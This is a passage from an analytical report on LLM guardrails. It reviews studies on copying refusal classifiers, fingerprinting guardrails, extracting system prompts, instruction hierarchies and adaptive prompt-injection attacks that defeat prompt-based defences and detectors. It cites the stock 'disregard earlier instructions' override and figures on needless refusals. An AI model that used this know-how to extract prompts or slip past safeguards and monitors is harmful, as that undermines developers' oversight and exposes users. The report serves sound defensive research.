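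Average harmfulness is also an indirect measure of copying, because two systems can have the same average but refuse different messages. Yao and colleagues report that their surrogates could tell malicious requests from harmless ones with 84–90% accuracy, but they appear to have measured this against the datasets' labels, not against the decisions of ChatGPT and the other originals. The paper doesn't report how often a surrogate and its original made the same decision on the same message.

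The $85 comes from a test of how quickly the surrogate learned. Yao and colleagues define learning progress as:

progress = (*T*(original) − *T*(base)) / (*T*(surrogate) − *T*(base))

*T* is the harmfulness score, and the base is presumably the Llama model before training. This fraction seems to be upside down. A surrogate that had learned almost nothing would score nearly the same as the base, making the denominator tiny and the "progress" enormous. This may only be a misprint, but it's unclear what the reported rise from 0.73 to 1.0 means.

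The study shows that a customer with a small budget can train a model to behave somewhat more like a commercial system, but it provides much weaker evidence that the customer can extract the system's guardrail.

### Whose refusals did they copy?

Another problem with the study, which better scores would not solve, is that Yao and colleagues saw only the final text. They describe a guardrail as a separate stage that filters what the model writes, but a chat model's training also makes it refuse many requests without a guardrail. When ChatGPT declines a request, a customer can't easily tell whether a guardrail caused the refusal.

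How much this matters is clear from an experiment by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They placed WildGuard, an open guardrail, in front of two open models and counted the refusals from each component. This was easy for them because they ran the system themselves, and WildGuard's blocks always produced the same fixed message. If *G* is the number of guardrail blocks and *M* the number of refusals by the model, then:

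guardrail's share = *G* / (*G* + *M*)

When the researchers sent disguised harmful requests, WildGuard blocked 28–30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34–44, so WildGuard accounted for 41–45% of the requests stopped. Its share was 0% when the requests arrived as images, which it can't read. Its share was 99% when the researchers showed it the original, undisguised requests, but no guardrail in a real product would see those.

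A surrogate trained on such a system's refusals would learn a mixture of the guardrail's behavior and the model's. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to predict whether a request will fail. But calling the surrogate a copy of the guardrail would be misleading, since more than half of the refusals in the realistic text test came from the model.

Outsiders may be able to tell guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) did this using differences in wording, timing and network responses, with an average F1 score of 98%. A future copying study could use a similar method to train only on the guardrail's decisions.

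### Identifying the guardrail

An attacker may not need a copy if the company uses a guardrail that anyone can download. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Peering Behind the Shield*, 2025) developed a test that checks whether a chatbot uses a particular open guardrail, using only which messages the chatbot refuses. They tried it with WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two underlying models, they built 11 chatbots, one with no guardrail and ten with different ones. The test gave the right answer every time, and it was also right for all 36 chatbots in another experiment that combined different guardrails on inputs and outputs.

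The test for a guardrail can also detect other guardrails derived from it. Two Aegis guardrails, which their developers built by training Llama Guard further, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for Llama Guard, where any score above 0.5 counts as a match.

However, the attacker needs a list of candidate guardrails and a copy of each one. Yang and colleagues exclude rule-based filters and general models that work from a system prompt, and they describe identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a harder problem. Their result therefore doesn't cover a company that gives its own rubric to a general model.

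### Copying with access to the weights

Attackers can copy a safeguard better when they have the model itself. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Granite, four open-weight models trained to refuse harmful requests. They suspected that this training creates something like a safety classifier inside the model, which determines, before the model writes anything, whether it will refuse.

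A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers took the first part of the stack and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict whether the full model would refuse. Surrogates that used only a fifth of the layers reached F1 scores above 0.8 for all four models.

This study directly measured how closely the surrogate's decisions matched the original's, including the original's mistakes. In one collection, for example, Llama 2 refused 208 of 500 harmless requests, so a good surrogate had to refuse those 208 as well.

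The surrogates did worse on unfamiliar material. For Gemma, a surrogate with 20% of the layers reached an F1 score of 0.9 on the type of requests it was trained on, but a surrogate needed about 50% of the layers to reach that score on a different collection. The smaller surrogate had probably learned patterns of phrasing in the first collection.

The researchers also tested the surrogates on attack messages that had fooled the full models, since a faithful copy should make the same mistakes. Surrogates with less than half of the layers were unreliable on this test, but those with more than half of Llama 2's layers were fooled by over 95% of the messages that had fooled Llama 2.

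All this requires full access to the weights, and each surrogate contains part of the original model, so a ChatGPT customer couldn't do the same. The study also concerns refusals that come from training, so it doesn't show that anyone can recover a rule a developer has put in a prompt.

### Countermeasures

Yao and colleagues suggest making copying harder by watching for probing, revealing less to suspicious users, and changing the policy over time, but they tested none of these measures.

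Other researchers have tested the first idea on the copying of models in general. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 incoming messages with past messages from honest users. They turn each message into an embedding and calculate:

difference = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

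If the two batches contain similar messages, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. A large difference triggers an alarm. The detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches in which 10% of the messages came from the attacker, and 59% when that share was 5%.

The harm to honest users depends on what the company does after an alarm. If 5% of the messages in a batch of 1,500 come from an attacker, 75 are hostile and 1,425 are not, and the detector doesn't identify which are which. A company that blocked everyone in the batch would block mostly innocent people. Some honest users also behave like attackers, such as a teacher who tries 20 borderline requests on the homework assistant before letting a class use it.

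The tests covered attempts to copy abilities such as answering medical questions, and someone probing a guardrail might be easier or harder to spot. Sun and colleagues report that their attack on AI judges still worked against detectors of unusual queries.

The second measure, revealing less, can mean hiding probabilities, leaving out the reason for a refusal, or giving vague answers to users who seem suspicious. Hiding probabilities does most users no harm, but the attack by Sun and colleagues didn't need them, and it still worked when the defender slightly altered the judge's outputs. Leaving out reasons does more harm. If the assistant mistakes a student's own draft for a request to cheat, the student needs to know why it refused in order to correct the misunderstanding. Even vague answers can't hide whether the assistant provided the essay.

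*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark that tests ten defences against six ways of copying a model's general abilities. It includes attackers who reword the protected answers before training on them. A similar benchmark for guardrails would let researchers compare these countermeasures on a guardrail's decisions.

Changing the policy over time makes an existing surrogate out of date, but it also means the assistant might accept an honest user's request on Monday and refuse the same one on Tuesday. The developer also has to test each new version. The benefit may be small, because most decisions will stay the same. If a surrogate agrees with 90% of the original's decisions and the developer changes 5% of them, the surrogate will still agree with at least 85%. Larger changes would reduce agreement further, but if copying really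 costs less than $85, the attacker can make a new surrogate.

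## How much does knowing the rubric help an attacker?

A student who knows the exact wording of the homework assistant's rule still has to get the assistant to write an essay. The wording may help, for example by showing which requests the rule doesn't cover, or it may add little to what the student could have guessed after two refusals. Developers disagree about how much knowing the wording helps, and so about whether to keep safety instructions secret.

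### The arguments for secrecy and for publishing

People who favour secrecy can accept that some attackers will extract the text. They argue that secrecy is still worth keeping as one layer among several, because extraction takes time, money and repeated questions that a detector may notice. This will probably deter casual attackers, such as bored students. Keeping the text secret also takes the developer almost no work or money.

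Opponents of secrecy apply Kerckhoffs's principle to prompts. They argue that a defence that stops working once people read it has already failed, because the developer can't know who has read it. Secrecy also hinders the wrong people, since someone determined to break the assistant will try to extract its rule, while a teacher who only wants to check the rule usually won't. If the developer publishes the rule, the teacher can point out, for example, that it covers essays but not speeches.

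Publishing also lets outsiders compare a product's behaviour with its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. It is a training document, not a system prompt, but the case for publishing it is similar. Anthropic admits that Claude might not always live up to the document, but still considers it important to be open about its intentions. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*, the company presents the text as a way for readers to tell intended from unintended behaviour. Without it, a user who gets an odd refusal can't easily tell whether it is a policy or a mistake.

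Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that an outsider, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the constitution in late 2025, before Anthropic published it, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that it was part of the model's training. The version Anthropic released in January 2026 has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published for Opus 4.5.

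Most other developers keep their system prompts secret, according to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. How much this protects them depends on how much more often attackers succeed when they know the text.

### Measuring the advantage

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, propose a measure they call adversarial utility:

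adversarial utility = (attack success rate with the extracted prompt) − (attack success rate without it)

If students get an essay in 10% of attempts without the rule and in 30% with it, the rule's adversarial utility is 20 percentage points. A weak safeguard can also have a low value, because if students already succeed in 95% of attempts without the rule, knowing it can add at most five points.

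The researchers built ExtraHerO, a program that reconstructs a hidden prompt one section at a time, using only the system's visible output. They tested it on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, ranging from character descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. They then used prompt injection, with and without the extracted text, to try to make each chatbot print a fixed, harmless sentence.

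The table includes two earlier extraction methods, output2prompt and T-GPS, and the crude method of simply asking for the instructions. "Key terms" are words that matter to how the prompt works, such as those that state the assistant's role, subject and restrictions.

| Source of the extracted text | Key terms recovered | Injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% |
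| Direct request | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

By the definition above, ExtraHerO's text has an adversarial utility of about 63 points, and the crude method's text about 41. If the extracted text caused these gains, that would be a strong argument for secrecy.

### Did the extracted text cause the gain?

Without the extracted text, the researchers used a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions, one of the oldest and best-known forms of prompt injection. With the extracted text, they used a milder request that presented the harmless sentence as an acknowledgement. The improvement could therefore have come from the change in wording or from the extracted text.

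The output2prompt results suggest that the wording mattered a good deal, because injection success tripled even though the method recovered almost none of the key terms. In one of the paper's examples, the direct request didn't recover any of the prompt's instructions either. An inventory assistant replied that it could help if the user supplied a product number, and the researchers counted this reply as the extracted text. An attacker who attached that reply to an injection would be using hardly any knowledge of the prompt.

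Li and colleagues instead argue that the weaker methods succeed because an attack mainly needs the prompt's critical constraints and can work despite errors in everything else. That is hard to reconcile with the success of a method that recovered 0.34% of the key terms.

Comparing the extraction methods with each other is fairer because they all used the same milder request. The injection success rate with ExtraHerO's text was 23 points higher than with the direct request's and 36 points higher than with output2prompt's, so better extraction probably helped somewhat. But the texts also differed in length and format, and success did not closely follow how many key terms a method recovered. T-GPS recovered fewer key terms than the direct request, yet its injections succeeded far more often.

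The attacker's goal also differed from breaking a safety rule. GPT-4o is unlikely to refuse a harmless sentence, so the attacker only had to redirect it. A student who wants an essay has to get past a rule written to prevent that. The experiment did not test whether reading such a rule makes it easier to get past.

Li and colleagues also attacked six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. It is easier to see how a leaked prompt could help against agents, because their prompts list the actions they can take, and an attacker who knows an action's name can ask for it. They report that ExtraHerO improved adversarial utility by an average of 30.5% over earlier methods. This doesn't show how much knowing a safety rubric would help, because the instructions again differed between the tests with and without the extracted prompt, and action names are not safety rules.

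### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would use the same instruction throughout and change only the text that accompanies it. Researchers could compare:

- no additional text;
- unrelated text of the same length;
- a guess at the prompt, based on the product's public description;
- the extracted text;
- the real prompt.

The unrelated text would show whether any long addition makes the attack work better. The guess matters because attackers rarely start with no information. Anyone who reads an advertisement for the homework assistant can guess that it has a rule against writing essays. The value of a leak is what the real wording adds:

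value of a leak = (success rate with the real prompt) − (success rate with an informed guess)

This test could underestimate the value of a leak, because an attacker who has read a rule can design a new attack around it. A second experiment could give two groups of attackers the same time and number of attempts but show the rule to only one group. Graders should not know which group obtained a reply, and should count it as a success only if it breaks the rule.

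### Does a secrecy instruction reduce the advantage?

Li and colleagues repeated the extraction after adding a plain instruction not to reveal the system prompt. ExtraHerO's recovery of key terms fell from 49.90% to 14.60%, but the overall similarity between its text and the original fell only from 81.41 to 72.64 out of 100. The 49.90% rate was higher than in the main experiment, so they may have used a different set of prompts.

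The one-sentence defence removed most of what the attacker had learned when measured by key terms, but little when measured by similarity, much as in the tests of JustAsk.

Li and colleagues introduced the key-term measure because common similarity measures can give a high score to a copy that gets the prompt's meaning wrong. In their example, the prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar and the copy tells it to refuse. The copy scored 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, although an attacker who relied on it would have the rule backwards. Counting key terms might not catch this error either, because the reversed copy contains most of the same terms.

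The experiment can't show which measure better predicts an attacker's success, because the researchers did not repeat the injections with the poorer texts. The injections might have worked nearly as well with those texts, since output2prompt's texts contained almost no key terms and still accompanied a 40.67% success rate. The extraction methods weren't designed to get around the secrecy instruction, so a determined attacker might recover more than 14.60%.

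### Attackers who know the prompts and attackers who don't

*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. Its defence against prompt injection, also called SecInfer, has a model answer the same request several times, five by default. For each answer, software randomly picks a system prompt from a small set, each encouraging a slightly different way of reasoning. It then discards answers that don't fit the user's task and chooses among the rest, by majority vote for multiple-choice questions and with the help of a judge model for open ones. An injection can therefore fail even if it controls three of the five answers.

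The researchers tested two attackers who differed only in whether they knew the system prompts. Both had the model's weights and used a computer search to tune the injected text. One tuned it against the real prompts and the other against substitutes.

Knowing the prompts barely helped the attacker take control. The highest success rate on any of the six tasks was 6% for the attacker who knew the prompts and 3% for the one who didn't. Without SecInfer, the attack with substitute prompts succeeded 54–81% of the time.

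However, knowing the prompts did far more damage to the system's work for the user. The table shows its scores on the user's own task, where 1 is perfect:

| User's task | No attack | Prompts unknown | Prompts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| General exam questions | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Graduate science questions | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Questions about stories | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
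| Questions about a paragraph | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Short factual questions | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The first three tasks have four options each, so random guessing would score about 0.25. The system scored much lower than that when the attacker knew the prompts.

The value of secrecy therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Knowing the prompts gave an advantage of at most four points to attackers who wanted the system to carry out a task of their choice, but it was valuable to those who only wanted to make the system useless. The researchers reasonably conclude that keeping the prompts confidential helps SecInfer remain useful under attack.

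This is only indirect evidence about safety rules. SecInfer's prompts give general reasoning advice, such as thinking step by step, and contain nothing an attacker might want to break. Both attackers also had the model's weights, which a student using the homework assistant would not have.

### Defences that rely on a secret key

Some defences include a secret that works more like a cryptographic key. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks outside material, such as a web page, for injected instructions before the main model uses it. The detector is a language model. Software gives it a secret, random seven-character string, tells it to repeat the string and ignore what follows, and then adds the material. If the string is missing from the output, the software flags the material as contaminated, because something in it has probably diverted the detector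 from its task.

The researchers trained the detector to be easier for injections to divert than an ordinary model, which makes it a more sensitive alarm. They assumed the attacker knew its weights and the wording of its instruction, but not the random string. Keeping only the string secret fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than hiding a safety rule does. A string of seven capital letters has about eight billion possibilities, and the developer can replace it without changing what the defence does.

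In its developers' tests, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also missed no more than 6% of the attacks designed against it, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. It missed 87% of those attacks. In that case the attacker can change the text being judged instead of injecting an instruction, so the text contains no injected instruction to stop the detector from repeating its string.

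Later attacks were more successful. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports that the key in such schemes is "not truly hidden from an adaptive adversary", and Nasr and colleagues bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tested. The detector has to read the key together with the attacker's text, so an attacker who influences the detector can succeed without learning the key.

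### Do precise rules give attackers a clearer target?

A developer who expects attackers to read a rubric also has to decide how precise to make it. The details that guide the classifier also show an attacker exactly what it looks for.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested this with rubrics for AI judges that score answers from 0 to 10. For each criterion, an attacking model read the text and wrote 500 answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored the answers. Another model, which did not see the scores, then decided whether the high-scoring answers were genuine or exploited the criterion. The researchers calculated:

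fool rate = (answers that score at least 7 and exploit the criterion) / (all attempts)

The PReMISE paper compared rubrics from several automatic methods, including its own. It also measured how well different judges agreed when using the same rubric, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Rubric | Fool rate | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
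| Inverse Constitutional AI | .517 | .558 |
| PReMISE, first version | .464 | .531 |
| AgentEval | .330 | .582 |
| Auto-Rubric | .297 | .319 |

Roy and colleagues attribute the difference between PReMISE's .464 and AgentEval's .330 to PReMISE's more specific criteria, which they argue give the attacker a precise target. This is plausible, but the rubrics also differed in other ways. For example, PReMISE's had 20 criteria and AgentEval's had four. The broad rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI, which averaged about three criteria, were the easiest to exploit, so vagueness alone evidently doesn't protect a rubric.

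The absolute rates are also uncertain, because people who checked the exploits the model had identified agreed with about 73% of them. The study only compares rubrics that the attacker can see, so it doesn't measure the effect of hiding them. Roy and colleagues also say their method isn't intended for safety rules.

The drawback of vagueness is clearest for Auto-Rubric, which the researchers also count among the less specific rubrics. It was the hardest to fool, but its judges agreed with each other much less than PReMISE's did, and its results changed more when the researchers reworded the criteria. For a safety rubric, such disagreement would mean that the same reply might pass one classifier and fail another. AgentEval's rubrics avoided this problem, as they were both harder to fool than PReMISE's and more consistent.

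Roy and colleagues then tried to make their criteria harder to exploit without making them vaguer. A model analyzed the criteria's failures and proposed edits, such as naming something that should not earn credit, capping the score when an essential element was missing, or splitting a broad criterion into parts. The researchers accepted an edit only if it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement on a set of development examples. In the final test, the fool rate fell from .464 to .360, while agreement fell slightly, from .531 to .519. When they aimed only to lower the fool rate, it fell to .299, but agreement dropped to .488.

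### The trade-off in the homework rule

The homework company faces the same choice. It could write a vague rule:

> Do not do the student's work for them.

A student gains little from reading this rubric, but it also gives the classifier little guidance. One model might block a simple outline while another allows a complete introduction. Honest students wouldn't know what to expect, and a teacher would struggle to tell whether a refusal was a mistake.

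The company could instead write a precise rule:

> Do not write more than two consecutive sentences that the student could hand in.

Different classifiers would probably apply this rule more consistently, and an honest student could plan around it. But a dishonest student who reads it also learns that two sentences at a time are acceptable. Knowing the wording helps an attacker here because the rule prohibits less than the company wants to prevent.

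Following the approach of Roy and colleagues, the company could keep the rule specific and close the gap:

> Do not write prose that the student could hand in as part of an essay. Count short passages from the same conversation together. Example sentences that explain a point of grammar are allowed.

This version depends less on secrecy, because reading it no longer reveals an easy way around it. But the classifier needs to see the whole conversation, and it may wrongly block a student who has asked for many short examples. Publishing the rule would help teachers find these problems and cases the company forgot, such as translating an essay that someone else wrote.

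The company could explain what the assistant will and won't do without revealing its test questions or how many suspicious requests trigger a review. Students don't need these details to use the assistant, and the company can easily change them if they leak.

Before deciding, the company could run the two-group experiment on its own rule. If students who had read the rule got essays no more often than those who hadn't, secrecy would add little protection. If they got them much more often, secrecy might give the company some time, but the company would still need to fix the rule, because some students will find out about it.

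## How well do safety instructions hold against attackers who adapt?

The developer's safety instruction and the attacker's text reach the model through the same channel, so the instruction's strength depends on how well the model has learned which text to prioritize and on how hard the attacker tries.

### How models learn to rank instructions

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the paper behind OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Mini, define the ranking as a process of elimination. It starts with *B*₀, the set of all possible replies, and takes the messages in order of rank: system, developer, user, tool. If *C*ᵢ is the set of replies that message *i* permits, then:

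*B*ᵢ = the replies in both *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ, if there are any; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

The homework company's rule forbids any reply that contains an essay. It still allows an outline in French, so the model should write one if the student asks. If the student asks for an essay, the model should disregard that request and choose a reply that the rule allows.

Training only rewards replies that are consistent with this elimination, and no part of the model carries it out. For GPT-5 Mini, a second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised each one based on whether GPT-5 Mini had followed it, within a fixed number of tries.

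A model could also earn these rewards by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these examples out, the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The training also made written safety policies more effective. With a policy in its system prompt, the retrained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5 Mini. It was safer in every category of harm even when both models had the same policy.

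Other models have learned the ranking less well, or not at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test of eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message in only 13% of conflicts. By adjusting the model's internal state as it ran, the researchers raised this to 53% on four of the conflicts, a partial shift that would not happen if the ranking were an enforced rule.

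### How well current models follow the ranking

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt prohibited, and models upheld the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. In the others, a tool returned text, such as an email or a web page, containing an instruction the user had not given, and models resisted that instruction 69.6% of the time on average. The table shows a selection of the results.

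| Model | Upheld system prompt against user | Resisted instructions in tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Grok's results show that a model can score high in one column without scoring high in the other. Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. Models kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time, but obeyed system prompts that banned all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

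McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system prompt. Average compliance was 78.3% with a plain rule and 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. It was 85.0% with a third version, which scripted the refusal. To comply with that version, a reply had to both keep the rule and follow the script, so the lower score doesn't show that models broke the rule more often.

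A detailed warning about tool text raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. This is more encouraging than the result from an earlier benchmark, IHEval. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that IHEval found little benefit from stating the ranking in the prompt. But the warning's effect varied widely between models. It raised Grok 4.20's score from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite only went from 31.6% to 35.2%, so a developer would have to test the warning on the model it plans to use.

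### Failures without an attacker

Models also break rules when nobody is trying to make them, as in Mu and colleagues' test with up to twenty rules, described earlier. Long conversations are another difficulty. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites a 2024 benchmark, SysBench, as evidence that even basic control through system messages is brittle over many turns.

Mu and colleagues built a benchmark called RealGuardrails from 14 system prompts based on real ones. In 504 of its test cases, the conversation begins with many examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. Another 239 cases are handwritten messages that either fit the system prompt or plainly conflict with it, without using any attack tricks. When Guo and colleagues ran the benchmark, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.88 on the cases with unrelated examples and 0.82 on the handwritten ones. The retrained version scored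 0.95 and 0.89, so it still failed about one in nine of the handwritten cases.

Ranking messages doesn't resolve conflicts between two rules in the same message. Guo and colleagues gave a monitoring model a policy under which the later instruction takes precedence. Suppose the homework assistant's prompt begins by prohibiting whole paragraphs and ends by telling the model to illustrate every piece of advice with an example. If a student asks how to write an introduction, the later rule favours writing a sample introduction, which is probably not what the company wanted.

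Many assistants are also supposed to stick to one narrow job. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 open-weight models the system prompts of 21 such assistants, including one that only books medical appointments. They asked questions within the assistant's job, exam questions that had nothing to do with it, and the same exam questions reworded to sound relevant. These are the English results for four of the larger models:

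| Model | Accepted relevant questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral refused far more of the disguised questions than the others, but it also turned away more than a quarter of the relevant ones.

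The paper states that models miss 12.24% of plain off-topic questions on average, and 70.72% when the questions are disguised. The first figure is the average for Qwen, Gemma and Llama in the table, but the second seems to be a mistake. The three models' failure rate rises by 70.72 percentage points, to 82.96%.

Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive" because they tailored the questions to each assistant. But a model wrote the questions in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing the replies. An attacker who revised them would probably succeed more often. Honest users can also make requests that conflict with a rule without mentioning it. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models upheld the system prompt slightly less often when the conflict was unstated (83.1%) than when the request openly challenged the rule (85.8%).

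### Three ways to strengthen a prompt

Researchers have proposed several additions to the prompt that should make it harder to override. Two of them are meant for prompt injection.

Spotlighting inserts special markers throughout untrusted text, such as a web page that a student wants summarised, and adds an instruction not to trust any orders in the marked text. Prompt Sandwiching puts a second copy of the student's request after the web page, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

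Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is meant to defend against jailbreaks by adding a safety text to the prompt. A computer program develops this text by repeatedly calculating which changes would help the model resist a collection of known attacks, then making those changes.

All three leave the decision to the model. Spotlighting works only if the model treats the marked text differently, and nothing prevents it from following an instruction between the markers. Repeating the student's request doesn't help much if the injected text is written to look like a step in carrying out that request.

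### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues tested these three defences and nine others with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tuned to each defence. They tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated email, calendars and chat. The benchmark's own fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. The researchers then used a search program in which one language model wrote new injections, another scored the results, and the first used the scores to write better ones. They report success rates above 95% against both defences.

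RPO did no better on a set of harmful requests. An attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded in 98% of cases, and a method that calculates its changes from the target model's weights succeeded in 96%.

The full results, which include the same models without any defence, suggest that the two defences were weaker than the contrast between 1% and 95% makes them seem. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, followed by that of the adaptive search.

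| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 35% / 100% | 5% / 96% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 28% / 99% | 1% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 25% / 100% | 4% / 99% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, it let through only 5% of the fixed attacks. On Gemini and Llama, the two defences made only a modest difference, even against the fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini stopped every fixed attack without any defence, so the fixed test could not have shown an improvement on that model.

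GPT-5 Mini is also an exception to the 95% figure. Spotlighting reduced the search program's success on it from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The reduction may be partly luck, because the search ran only once per test case and its results vary a lot. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would also succeed often against GPT-5 Mini with a larger budget.

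The researchers gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write up to 800 injections per test case, but rarely needed that many. Against Gemini, the median successful search took 13 attempts without a defence and 14 with either defence, few enough for a patient person to make by hand.

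The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, but these totals depend on how many people tried, so the success rate per submission is more informative. For each defence, participants attacked one task with and without it on six model set-ups, and did not know when a defence was present. Attacks succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of the set-ups, and less often on the other two. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without.

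Spotlighting may not have caused the increase, because participants could choose how much effort to put into each challenge. But there is little sign in the contest results that it helped. The choice of model mattered much more. On GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded with or without either defence.

People were also better than the search program at getting past the defences. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked, while the program succeeded on 69% of them.

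### Why fixed tests mislead

Fixed and adaptive tests measure different things:

- fixed-test rate = the average success of attacks that someone wrote beforehand
- adaptive rate = the success of the best attack found after trying out the defence

A defence can block every attack on a well-known list but may barely reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to it. This is a particular risk with methods such as RPO, which choose their text by testing it on known attacks.

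Other researchers have found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, showed that even without an adaptive attacker, defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

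Fixed tests also go out of date. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have saturated the older injection benchmarks since autumn 2025, so those benchmarks can no longer show which model is safer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for jailbreaks, based on attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that kept revising the request.

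Test results for a single model can vary widely. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool text. Anthropic's own figures, reported by VentureBeat, show that an attack in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. But when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, they still succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

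Part of that contrast comes from the different settings, but the rise from 17.8% to 78.6% happened within one setting. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 95% after about 15 attempts. The slower rise suggests that some cases were much harder than others, and that in some the attack might never have succeeded.

Newer models do better. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and about 0.05% of its direct attacks succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages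 and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time on average.

These improvements are substantial, but they come largely from training, so they don't show that a developer's own safety text has become much harder to override. Guo and colleagues tested that more directly. They paid 127 people, with a bounty for success, to attack simple rules such as a ban on a particular word. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained version (52 compared with 33). When a second copy of the model also checked each reply, they succeeded on 7.1%.

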